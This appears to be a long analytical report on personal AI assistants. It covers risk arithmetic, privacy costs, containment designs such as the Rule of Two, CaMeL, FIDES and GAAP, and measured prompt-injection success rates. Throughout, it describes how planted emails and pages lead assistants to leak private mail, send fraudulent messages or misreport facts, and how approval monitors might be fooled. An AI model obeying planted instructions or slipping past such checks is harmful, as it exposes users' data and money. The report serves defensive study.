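Critics can object that nobody can use the test without knowing the probabilities. In SEON's survey, 43% of respondents weren't confident they could judge whether an agent's request was legitimate, and estimating the chance of a serious loss over a year is harder still. Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed, but those rates vary with the assistant and the attacker, and they don't measure how often a particular user will face an attack.

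But users only need to know whether the yearly chance of a loss is above or below the break-even point, not its exact value. Someone who thinks it is between 0.5% and 3% can accept the risk of losing $5,000, because the whole range is below the break-even point of 12%. For a $50,000 loss, the break-even point is 1.2%, which is inside that range, so the test is inconclusive.

Siegler's approach was to try the assistants and relax as they proved reliable. This works well for common errors, such as regularly overlooking important messages, but badly for rare ones. If a user gives an assistant 120 errands in a year and nothing goes wrong, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 120, or 2.5%. In the worked example, the required failure rate for a $5,000 loss was one in 1,000. Establishing that would take about 3,000 errands without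 a loss, or 25 years at the same pace. For a $50,000 loss, it would take 250 years.

A company with millions of users could see that many errands in a day, so it can estimate the risk much better, provided it finds out when something goes wrong. Even then, the rule of thumb assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but it could change if attackers find a new trick.

Fredrikson suggests asking the assistant for a plain-language summary of how it did each task. This should help a user spot misunderstandings. It protects less against manipulation, because the summary comes from the same assistant that the attacker may have fooled.

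### Losses that a household cannot absorb

The expected-value test treats a 1.2% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $600. Most people would rather pay the $600, which is why they buy insurance. Economists often correct for this by valuing money on a logarithmic scale, on which losing half your savings is as bad as doubling them is good. For someone with $60,000 in savings, the break-even chance of a $50,000 loss then falls from 1.2% to about 0.6%. For someone with $1 million, it barely changes.

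If the user has less than $50,000, the logarithmic scale rules out accepting any chance of the loss. This is too strict, since people accept small risks of ruin whenever they drive a car. But it does show that the same assistant can be a good bet for a wealthy user and a bad one for a poor user. *L* is also smaller if a bank or the assistant's maker would refund the loss.

Some harms are hard to measure in money. If an assistant sends someone's medical history to their employer, a refund can't undo the disclosure. Defenders can assign *L* a large value, but the result then depends almost entirely on the value they choose.

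### Harm to people who never agreed

Franco accepts that his assistants know about sensitive family matters. His relatives may not have been asked, and any leak would expose them too. The defenders' test counts only the user's costs, but other people's are easy to add. If a leak costs the user $5,000 and each of 200 correspondents $50, the total is $15,000, and the break-even chance of a leak falls from 12% to 4%.

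The correspondents also get little or nothing in return. Siegler jokes that anyone who hasn't heard from him should blame his AI agent. If the agent wrongly treats a message as unimportant, the sender bears the consequences. Human assistants have long read their employers' mail and lost letters, but until now few people had an assistant, and anyone writing to a friend could reasonably assume that only the friend would see the message.

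### Costs when nothing goes wrong

Some of the privacy loss happens without an accident, because the company running the assistant receives the user's data in normal operation. The probability of this loss is 100%, so all of it is subtracted from *V*. For a user who would pay $50 a month to keep a company out of their inbox, connecting the inbox reduces *V* by $600 a year.

How much the company sees depends on the product. According to Dellinger, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet collects purchase records that include the shop, items, prices and shipping details. OpenAI says it won't sell this information or share it for targeted advertising. Instinct can receive much more. Inc. Russia reports that Instinct can collect screenshots, keystrokes, audio and location, and that its terms allow it to store information from connected apps and train models on users' material unless they opt out. After disconnecting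 an account, users have to send a separate request to have the stored data deleted. Some early testers said the agent kept processing their email after they disconnected Gmail.

Public criticism can change such terms. Instinct removed the words "perpetual and irrevocable" from its licence after people objected in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *站風口？新創Instinct估值飆至百億美元*, a Taiwanese report. Users also have to believe the company's promises. On the day Zuckerberg announced the 10 million accounts, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy.

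Franco's comparison with advertising platforms only partly supports his view. An assistant may well give people more in return for their data than advertisers did. But an inbox contains things that people never shared with an advertising platform, and connecting it to Muse adds to what Meta already knows about them. People who regret giving their data to advertising platforms have no obvious reason to give an assistant access to their inbox.

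### Whom the assistant works for

The test also assumes that the assistant tries to serve its user. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on transactions Muse carries out, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually bring in more per American user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps earn. Shinn says half of the transactions on Instinct are for travel, and he expects most online spending to eventually go through assistants.

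Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that shoppers who used Walmart's own agent, Sparky, had baskets almost 40% larger than those who browsed normally. She thinks this could mean that some agents are pushing people to spend more. But people with long shopping lists may also be more likely to ask for help, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. A shop's own agent also has a more obvious reason to sell than an assistant that is supposed to work for the customer.

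Fees from shops can distort an assistant's choices. If every shop pays the same percentage, the company earns more when users buy more, but it has no reason to prefer one shop. If some shops pay more, it also has a reason to steer users towards them. Partnerships can have a similar effect without a fee. Muse can shop at Walmart but not at Amazon, so it may miss the lowest price even when searching for it. A user who overpays by $20 on one $200 purchase a month would lose $240 a year, and nobody would record the loss as a failure.

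The companies could reduce this problem by charging users instead. A subscriber can cancel if the assistant stops being useful, so the company has a reason to save that person money even when this means fewer purchases. Zuckerberg plans to collect both subscriptions and transaction fees. He also says that Muse is expensive to run and will become profitable only once its costs fall and its revenue grows, so the free assistant that people are judging today may come with different terms next year.

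## The view that access should be limited and widened in steps

A third group accepts that someone will sometimes fool the model, and asks how much harm the assistant could then do. That depends on containment, meaning limits outside the model on the damage a manipulated or mistaken assistant can cause. They judge each permission together with the limits around it. They would start with permissions whose worst outcome is bearable and add others as the limits improve.

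*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets out the reasoning most directly. An attacker can trick an agent into leaking documents if it has an external messaging tool, but not if it lacks one, whatever instructions it reads. Muruaga, an independent researcher, concludes that the damage from prompt injection depends on what the model is authorized to do as well as on how well it resists manipulation. Firms already limit employees' authority in this way. Many require a second signature on large payments, even from a bookkeeper they have trusted for years, because the rule limits the loss whoever makes the mistake.

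### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a well-known test for dangerous permissions. An attacker may be able to steal a user's data when one assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the assistant to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, however persuasive the instructions are.

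A way to send data out is the easiest ingredient to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but a web address can also carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. An assistant that can open links it writes itself can therefore leak data even if it can't send messages.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule based partly on Willison's warning, allows an agent no more than two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or booking a hotel. The third property is therefore broader than Willison's third ingredient and covers attacks that involve no theft.

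If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person must approve the agent's actions or the designer must provide some other reliable check. An agent can also swap one property for another partway through a task. For example, it could search the web without access to private files, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens them.

The rule applies to one session at a time because a new session starts with an empty context, so instructions planted in the old one are gone. This reasoning doesn't hold for assistants such as Muse, whose memory can carry a planted instruction into the next session.

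Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It also says the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or spam, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

### One inbox assistant in three set-ups

An inbox assistant could have one of three levels of permission. At the first, it reads mail and writes summaries. At the second, it also drafts replies, which the user checks and sends. At the third, it sends replies without asking. In Meta's example of an attack, a stranger's email tells the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them.

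| Set-up | Ingredients | Harm an attacker can still cause | Harm the assistant can still cause by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Private data and untrusted content | A false summary, or one that hides a message | It overlooks something important |
| Drafts for approval | All three, but the user controls the way out | A draft that contains false or private information | It writes a poor reply, which the user can correct |
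| Sends alone | All three | Private mail goes to a stranger, or friends receive a fraudulent message | It sends the wrong thing to the wrong person |

The first set-up satisfies the Rule of Two only if the assistant has no way to communicate externally. If it also has a browser, the attacker can tell it to visit a web address that contains the stolen text. The attacker could also have it request a password reset on a shopping site and open the link that arrives in the inbox.

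In the second set-up, the barrier is the user's decision to press send. A user who read the draft would have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's test. One line of private information in a long reply would be much easier to miss, so the barrier's value depends on how people respond to approval requests.

Designers can also choose a set-up between the second and the third. Meta suggests letting the assistant send mail on its own, but only to recipients the user trusts. The attacker then can't receive the bank statements, though the assistant could still send the user's friends a fraudulent message. Another option is to let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. This blocks the stranger's email, but a criminal who has taken over a friend's account could still get through. For the subscription errand, it would also block most of the receipts.

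In all three set-ups, the company that runs the assistant receives the user's mail, so the user is equally exposed to a breach at that company.

### Planning before reading

With permission settings alone, users often have to choose between a safe assistant and a useful one. Several research groups have tried to reduce this tradeoff by redesigning the software around the model so that the assistant can use untrusted text without following instructions in it.

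Willison proposed the basic pattern, which uses two language models, in 2023. The planner receives the user's request and controls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When a tool fetches an email, the software stores the text in a named variable. The planner receives only the name, which it can use to pass the text to another tool without reading it.

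Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the user asks CaMeL to put the gym's renewal date in the calendar. From that request alone, the planner writes a short program to find the gym's latest email, extract the renewal date and create an event. Ordinary software then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date, which the software stores in a variable and passes to the calendar tool without showing it to the planner. Before each step that could disclose data, the software checks the step against a fixed policy.

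If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it has no forwarding tool, and the program has no step that sends mail. The attacker can still put a false renewal date in the email.

The drawback is that the planner can't change its plan after seeing what the tools return. CaMeL can handle the renewal date, but it would struggle with a request such as "do what my manager asks in her last email". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which researchers plant attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

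Later tests found larger losses on less predictable tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to react to something unexpected. The paper proposes a rival system, but the 0% comes from AgentDyn's creators. Stanley and colleagues also ran CaMeL on OpenAI's GPT-5 because CaMeL did much worse on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily work better within limits like these.

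### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

A second design lets the planner read the hidden data, but doing so can limit what it may do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other records who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

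Before the assistant uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The assistant may take a consequential action, such as scheduling a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. It may send a message under the same condition, or if every recipient already has the right to read everything in the message. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could still send a project summary to people who had received all the original messages, but not to the stranger.

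FIDES also lets the planner learn a little about an untrusted email without reading it. For example, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether any of three emails requests a meeting, and accept only yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it. If the planner opens the full email instead, the software treats the whole session as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on.

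Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Switching on the policy cut the number of planted instructions that succeeded from 152 to zero. The code applies the same rule whatever the email says, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it, which is an advantage over training a model to resist planted instructions.

The zero has two qualifications. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company can't know in advance where real attacks will come from. They also excluded some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including ones that only changed the text the user would read.

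The policy also stopped the assistant from finishing many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks that assistants running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| AgentDojo tasks | No protection | Labels and policy only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

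Average completion across the four groups fell from about 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from the model, which mixed up variable names or fetched data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at greater length before answering, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with that model's 41%.

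An unprotected assistant may be the wrong comparison, though. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many agents already ask the user before every consequential action, and that labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner is given the policy and can take it into account. In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that always asked before consequential actions completed 24.3% of the tasks without involving the user, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

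Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is convenient, but the user has to read the entire email first, because the approval would also cover an eleventh job hidden in the small print.

### Tracking who receives which data

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, which trust both the user's request and the planner, Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, trusts neither. GAAP first appeared in April 2026 and is designed to prevent private data from reaching anyone the user hasn't approved.

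In the paper's example, an assistant checks the user in for a flight. GAAP keeps the user's date of birth in its own database, and the model receives only the name of the entry. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language, and GAAP runs the plan while tracking where each item of data goes. Before sending the date of birth to the airline, GAAP checks for a permission that covers that item and recipient. If it finds none, it asks the user and saves the answer.

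GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. Suppose the user later asks the assistant to email the check-in confirmation to a friend. Because the log records that the airline has the user's passport number, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing it and prompts the user for permission before sending. A system that tracked only a single session would miss this.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data. All seven attacks succeeded at least sometimes against an unprotected assistant, and five did against an assistant whose actions a second model had to approve. The researchers chose these attacks themselves, but GAAP's guarantee, like FIDES's, comes from code that an attacker can't manipulate with words.

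GAAP loses much less usefulness than the older designs because the planner can look at some results and write a new plan. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected assistant, 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks, and two fewer of the 20 tasks in the researchers' own set. For the first two comparisons, the researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure.

The other drawbacks are larger. With GAAP, the average AgentDojo or AgentDyn task took 188 seconds instead of 28 and cost about 51 cents instead of 18. The delay hardly matters for an assistant that works overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer. In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't remember earlier answers.

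GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it won't stop a planted instruction from making the assistant cancel the wrong subscription if doing so reveals no new data. Stanley and colleagues also describe a task in which the plan told the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a particular password. The model picked one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that address without checking it.

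### Permissions cut to the task

A simpler approach is to give the assistant only the tools it needs for the job. An assistant that summarises today's mail doesn't need to be able to make payments. Costa and colleagues tested a defence in which the model removes unnecessary tools before it reads any untrusted text. This reduced the number of successful planted instructions from 152 to 20. The defence takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can still misuse the remaining tools.

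Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, adds two rules that software outside the model enforces. The first is a list of forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an assistant with permission to read confidential documents and send external email can't do both in the same session. The second checks each action against the task the user declared at the start. If the assistant passes part of the work to another agent, that agent can receive fewer permissions than the assistant has, but never more.

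Muruaga tested these rules by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly after the assistant's first legitimate one, so the model had no chance to resist. The rules cut the success rate of data theft on AgentDojo from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that Muruaga classes as manipulation.

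Manipulation is harder to stop because the harmful action may be one that the task requires. An assistant cancelling subscriptions must be able to cancel them, and an attacker can direct it to cancel the wrong one. The rules reduced task completion by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in Muruaga's two settings. The guarantee about combinations also covers only combinations that someone thought to list.

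### What Muse and dots do

The companies that make the consumer assistants say they have adopted some of these ideas. Their accounts describe how the safeguards are intended to work but don't measure how often the safeguards work.

Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice-president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the company built Muse to "assume the agent may be under attack". Sheasha says each user's Muse has its own computer in the cloud, which Meta divides into two isolated parts. One contains the agent, its working files and the programs it runs. The other contains the security software and more sensitive data, and an attacker who gained full control of the first part would not automatically control the second. Separate models inspect what enters and leaves Muse's main model for signs of prompt injection.

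Meta hides passwords and card details from the model and also uses a separate system, the Sentinel, to review Muse's actions. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. In principle this covers web requests as well as emails, so it closes the gap that lets a read-only assistant with a browser leak data.

How well it does so depends on how the Sentinel decides. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that a language model makes at least some of the decisions. If so, the Sentinel is more like the second model that Stanley and colleagues tested than the fixed rules of FIDES, and an attacker might fool it too. The separation still helps, because the attacker has to get past two systems, and the first can't override the other.

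Meta's own Rule of Two is a useful test for Muse. When Muse reads an inbox, browses the web and sends mail, it has all three of the rule's properties, so it should need a person's approval or another reliable check. Its requests for approval meet that condition, but when users turn them off for tasks other than purchases, Muse satisfies the rule only if the Sentinel counts as reliable. In October 2025 Meta still preferred conventional software limits and human approval for this purpose, and said it was continuing to research oversight by other agents.

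Meta pays outsiders to look for weaknesses, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* mentions one flaw, made public on 21 September, that Meta has since patched.

OpenAI's dots switch between levels of access depending on what they are doing. A dot with no assigned task has read-only access, the first of the three inbox set-ups. This suits background work well because nobody is there to approve anything. The dot gains more powers once the user gives it a task.

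OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a protected workspace for each dot, custom rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests rules such as letting the dot draft emails but not send them until the user approves the exact wording and recipients. Such a rule should prevent many misunderstandings, but whether it stops an attacker depends on where the software applies it. Muruaga argues that an instruction to the model, such as "always ask before deleting", can't replace a barrier outside the model, because a manipulated model can ignore the instruction.

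Payment tools put limits on the purchase itself. Link, which Muse uses, provides a one-time card number, along with cover for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, so some mistakes can be reversed. ChatGPT Wallet adds a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, to the user's approval. But Tom's Guide notes that dots can also make approved purchases with cards already saved on a shop's website. The wallet's protection doesn't apply to those purchases, so anyone relying on it should also remove saved cards from the sites a dot can sign in to.

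### Errands that need all three ingredients

The main objection is that limiting access works best for the least useful assistants. To do the subscription errand, an assistant needs to read private receipts and emails from strangers, and to act on websites. Meta concedes that some of the most popular uses will be difficult to fit into its rule, especially background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

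Fewer tasks may have this problem than the objection suggests. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planner has to see the fetched data to decide what to do next. The planner had to in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, compared with about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks. The rest could run on a fixed plan, some with help from a quarantined model. But AgentDojo's tasks usually spell out what the user wants, whereas people give assistants vague instructions because they want the assistant to work out the details.

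Another approach is to split the task into sessions with different access. In the first, the assistant reads the receipts in the inbox without a browser and lists the subscriptions, and the user corrects the list. In the next, it has the list but no access to the inbox, and it signs in to one company's website at a time. The gym's website could still mislead the assistant, but it could then misuse only the gym account.

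The second session still technically breaks the Rule of Two, because it combines untrusted pages, access to an account and the power to act. Under the rule, a gym membership and ten years of private mail count equally as sensitive access. The rule helps identify dangerous designs but doesn't rank them by risk, so users also have to consider how much they could lose in each session.

### Permissions that are too coarse

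Critics can also say that the permissions people actually grant are too broad for access to be limited and widened in steps. An email provider's token can allow an assistant to read documents and send mail, but Muruaga points out that it can't include a ban on leaking the documents by mail. The assistant's maker has to enforce these finer limits itself, so the user relies on the maker's software. If the limit were in the token, the provider would enforce it even if the maker made a mistake.

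Better descriptions of each service would let GAAP ask whether the user wants to share one file with one recipient, rather than all their files with everyone the email service can reach. Stanley and colleagues say a description takes minutes to write. At ten minutes each, describing 10,000 services, roughly the number dots can connect to, would take one person about 1,700 hours. A large company could manage that, though somebody would also have to check the descriptions and update them when the services change.

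Ordinary websites are harder to handle. GAAP relies on services that offer software a fixed set of functions, and a gym's cancellation page doesn't. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia in a browser on copies of Reddit and the coding site GitLab, labelling visitors' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. Planted text diverted an unprotected assistant in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. But the user's tasks were only to upvote or comment on a post, so the assistant never had to read the untrusted text. The labels also depend on the site itself being honest, whereas in the errand the gym wrote both the newsletter and the cancellation page.

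### Reading alone can mislead

Even the most restricted set-up leaves one harm that none of these designs is meant to stop. A planted email could make the assistant report that the user's landlord has changed bank accounts. If the user trusts the summary and sends the rent to the new account, a criminal gets the money even though the assistant has sent nothing and paid nobody.

Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious result of prompt injection, and Costa and colleagues excluded such attacks from their count. That makes sense for measuring whether an assistant stays within its permissions, but it understates the danger to someone who acts on what the assistant tells them. People who read a fraudulent email about bank details may notice an odd address or a clumsy phrase. A summary can remove these clues and present the claim in the words of an assistant they trust.

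Kolluri and colleagues propose approval screens that show where data came from and whether the system trusts it. The same information would help in summaries. If the assistant reported that an unknown sender claims to be the landlord, and linked to the original email, the user could judge the claim. Users can also decide never to act on a summary alone when money is involved, though they would then save less time.

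### Reasons to take the next step

People who favor gradual access also need a criterion for widening it. The natural one is a trial without problems. A trial can reveal an assistant's common mistakes, so having it draft messages is a good test before letting it send them.

A trial with limited access is a poor test of how an assistant handles attacks. Criminals have little reason to target an assistant that can't send messages or make payments, so an assistant that had no problems in the trial may run into trouble once the user grants those powers. Its record from the trial can't show how much the new permissions change the risk.

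A better reason to widen access is a new limit that reduces the harm the wider permission could do, such as a short list of approved recipients. Companies could test such limits as Muruaga did, by assuming that the model has failed and recording what still gets through. The acceptable level of failure will differ by permission. Users can also make a step temporary or stop partway, as Siegler does by letting his assistants read his mail but not answer it.

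## How often current assistants are successfully manipulated

In tests from 2026, attack success rates against AI agents ranged from 0% to 100%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. The rates vary partly because some models resist planted instructions much better than others, and partly because the tests differ in what the assistant is doing, how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can learn from failures, and whether the product's safeguards are on.

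### The newest results

The test closest to everyday use of a personal assistant is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety testing of the model that runs dots. OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks meant to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, wrote the hostile emails. It had information about which tools the dot had and when the dot was supposed to ask the user. OpenAI ran this test 100 times, with 16,600 hostile emails in all, and counted no successful attacks.

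OpenAI also tested dots against an adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, which saw how the dot responded to each email and rewrote the email accordingly. It never succeeded in 100 series of attacks, totalling 2,638 attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attacker nearly always succeeded, but their assistant was instructed to act without checking with the user, whereas dots could stop and ask, and often did in the first test.

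By the same rule of thumb that applied to a year of trouble-free errands, 16,600 failed attacks show only that the success rate is below about 3 in 16,600, or 0.018%. That bound is too generous because each dot received 166 of the emails and may have grown warier as suspicious requests piled up. If each run counts as one trial, the test shows only that a barrage like this would succeed against fewer than about 3% of dots.

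Tests using GPT-Red may also overstate how well GPT-5.6 and Astra resist other attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to write training attacks for GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them, and it trained Astra in a similar way.

Human testers, who posed as colleagues, shopping websites and other AI agents, did find weaknesses. The dots resisted hidden instructions and hostile attachments, but had problems with how they handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules for asking and retested some scenarios. It then launched dots knowing that some attacks still worked, arguing that these usually took a lot of preparation, needed either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat. OpenAI gives no success rate for the human testers, so it is hard to tell how far above zero the real rate is.

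Most other results are for language models rather than finished assistants. Gray Swan AI, the security company that Fredrikson founded, runs contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on this benchmark for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 (the previous version), 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

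OpenAI reports that attacks on GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts. That is about four times Opus 5's rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies used different sets of Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on OpenAI's set of 1,810 attacks, which covers coding, tool use and operating a computer, compared with 20.0% on the set used for Opus 5. Comparisons within each set are more informative. Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's is a little over a third of Opus 4.8's, so both companies have made large gains in a short time.

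Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Earlier models did much worse on the LivePI benchmark. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every group-chat attack succeeded against all five models listed, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. There were only 15 such cases, but the true rate is unlikely to be below about 80%. Newer models may do better, and group chats would be a good place to test them because an assistant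 there reads messages from every member.

### Why similar tests give such different numbers

Anthropic has published results for several models with and without its safeguards, which show the safeguards' effect. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 from a later VentureBeat article.

| Model | Task | What the percentage counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
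|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browsing | Attacks that worked, by an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer on screen | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browsing | Attempts that worked | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, but a persistent attacker still got through to Opus 4.6 more than half the time. In July, Anthropic reported that no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

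The table doesn't reliably show which model is safest, probably because Anthropic's test attacks improved faster than its models. In the table, Opus 4.8 without safeguards was hijacked four times as often as Opus 4.5, which is six months older. But VentureBeat reports that in the May test the rate fell with each new generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

Success rates also depend on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts when writing code in a restricted environment, even with no safeguards. When it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools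 and outside content. Strangers can't usually type into someone else's assistant, so the results for outside content are the relevant ones for the subscription errand.

Readers also need to know the denominator of a success rate. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the share of all attacks that worked, with 100 attempts per scenario. A rate of 1.4% therefore means an average of 1.4 successes per scenario. The attacker might have succeeded once or twice in every scenario, or every time in 1.4% of them. The published figure fits either case, but the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

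The quality of the attacks can affect the success rate most of all. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's testers then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. That model is long out of date, so neither figure describes today's assistants, but the increase came entirely from better attacks on the same agent.

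Tests based on known attacks also become outdated. In April 2026, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through known attacks on connected apps, as VentureBeat pointed out. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because recent models scored so well that it no longer distinguished between them. A perfect score on an old test may mean that an assistant resists prompt injection in general, or only that it resists the attacks in that test.

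### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

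Some published results cover both a single attempt and many, so the formula can be checked against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
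| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high every time, and the gap is widest when the attacker has many attempts. One would expect this if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt against Opus 5 has a 6% chance of working in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 6% ÷ 30, or 0.2%. Fifteen attempts would succeed about 60% of the time in the weak scenario, or 2.0% of the time overall. The 0.2% and 2.0% rates both match what Anthropic measured. With 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario and still fail in the rest, so the overall rate would level off at about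 3.3%, while the formula predicts 18%.

The 3.3% is only an illustration, since other mixtures would also fit the two measurements, but it shows how a low average can mislead in both directions. Most users in this example would be completely safe however often someone attacked them. But an attacker who found the weak scenario would concentrate on it, and the success rate against people who used their assistants that way would be close to 100%.

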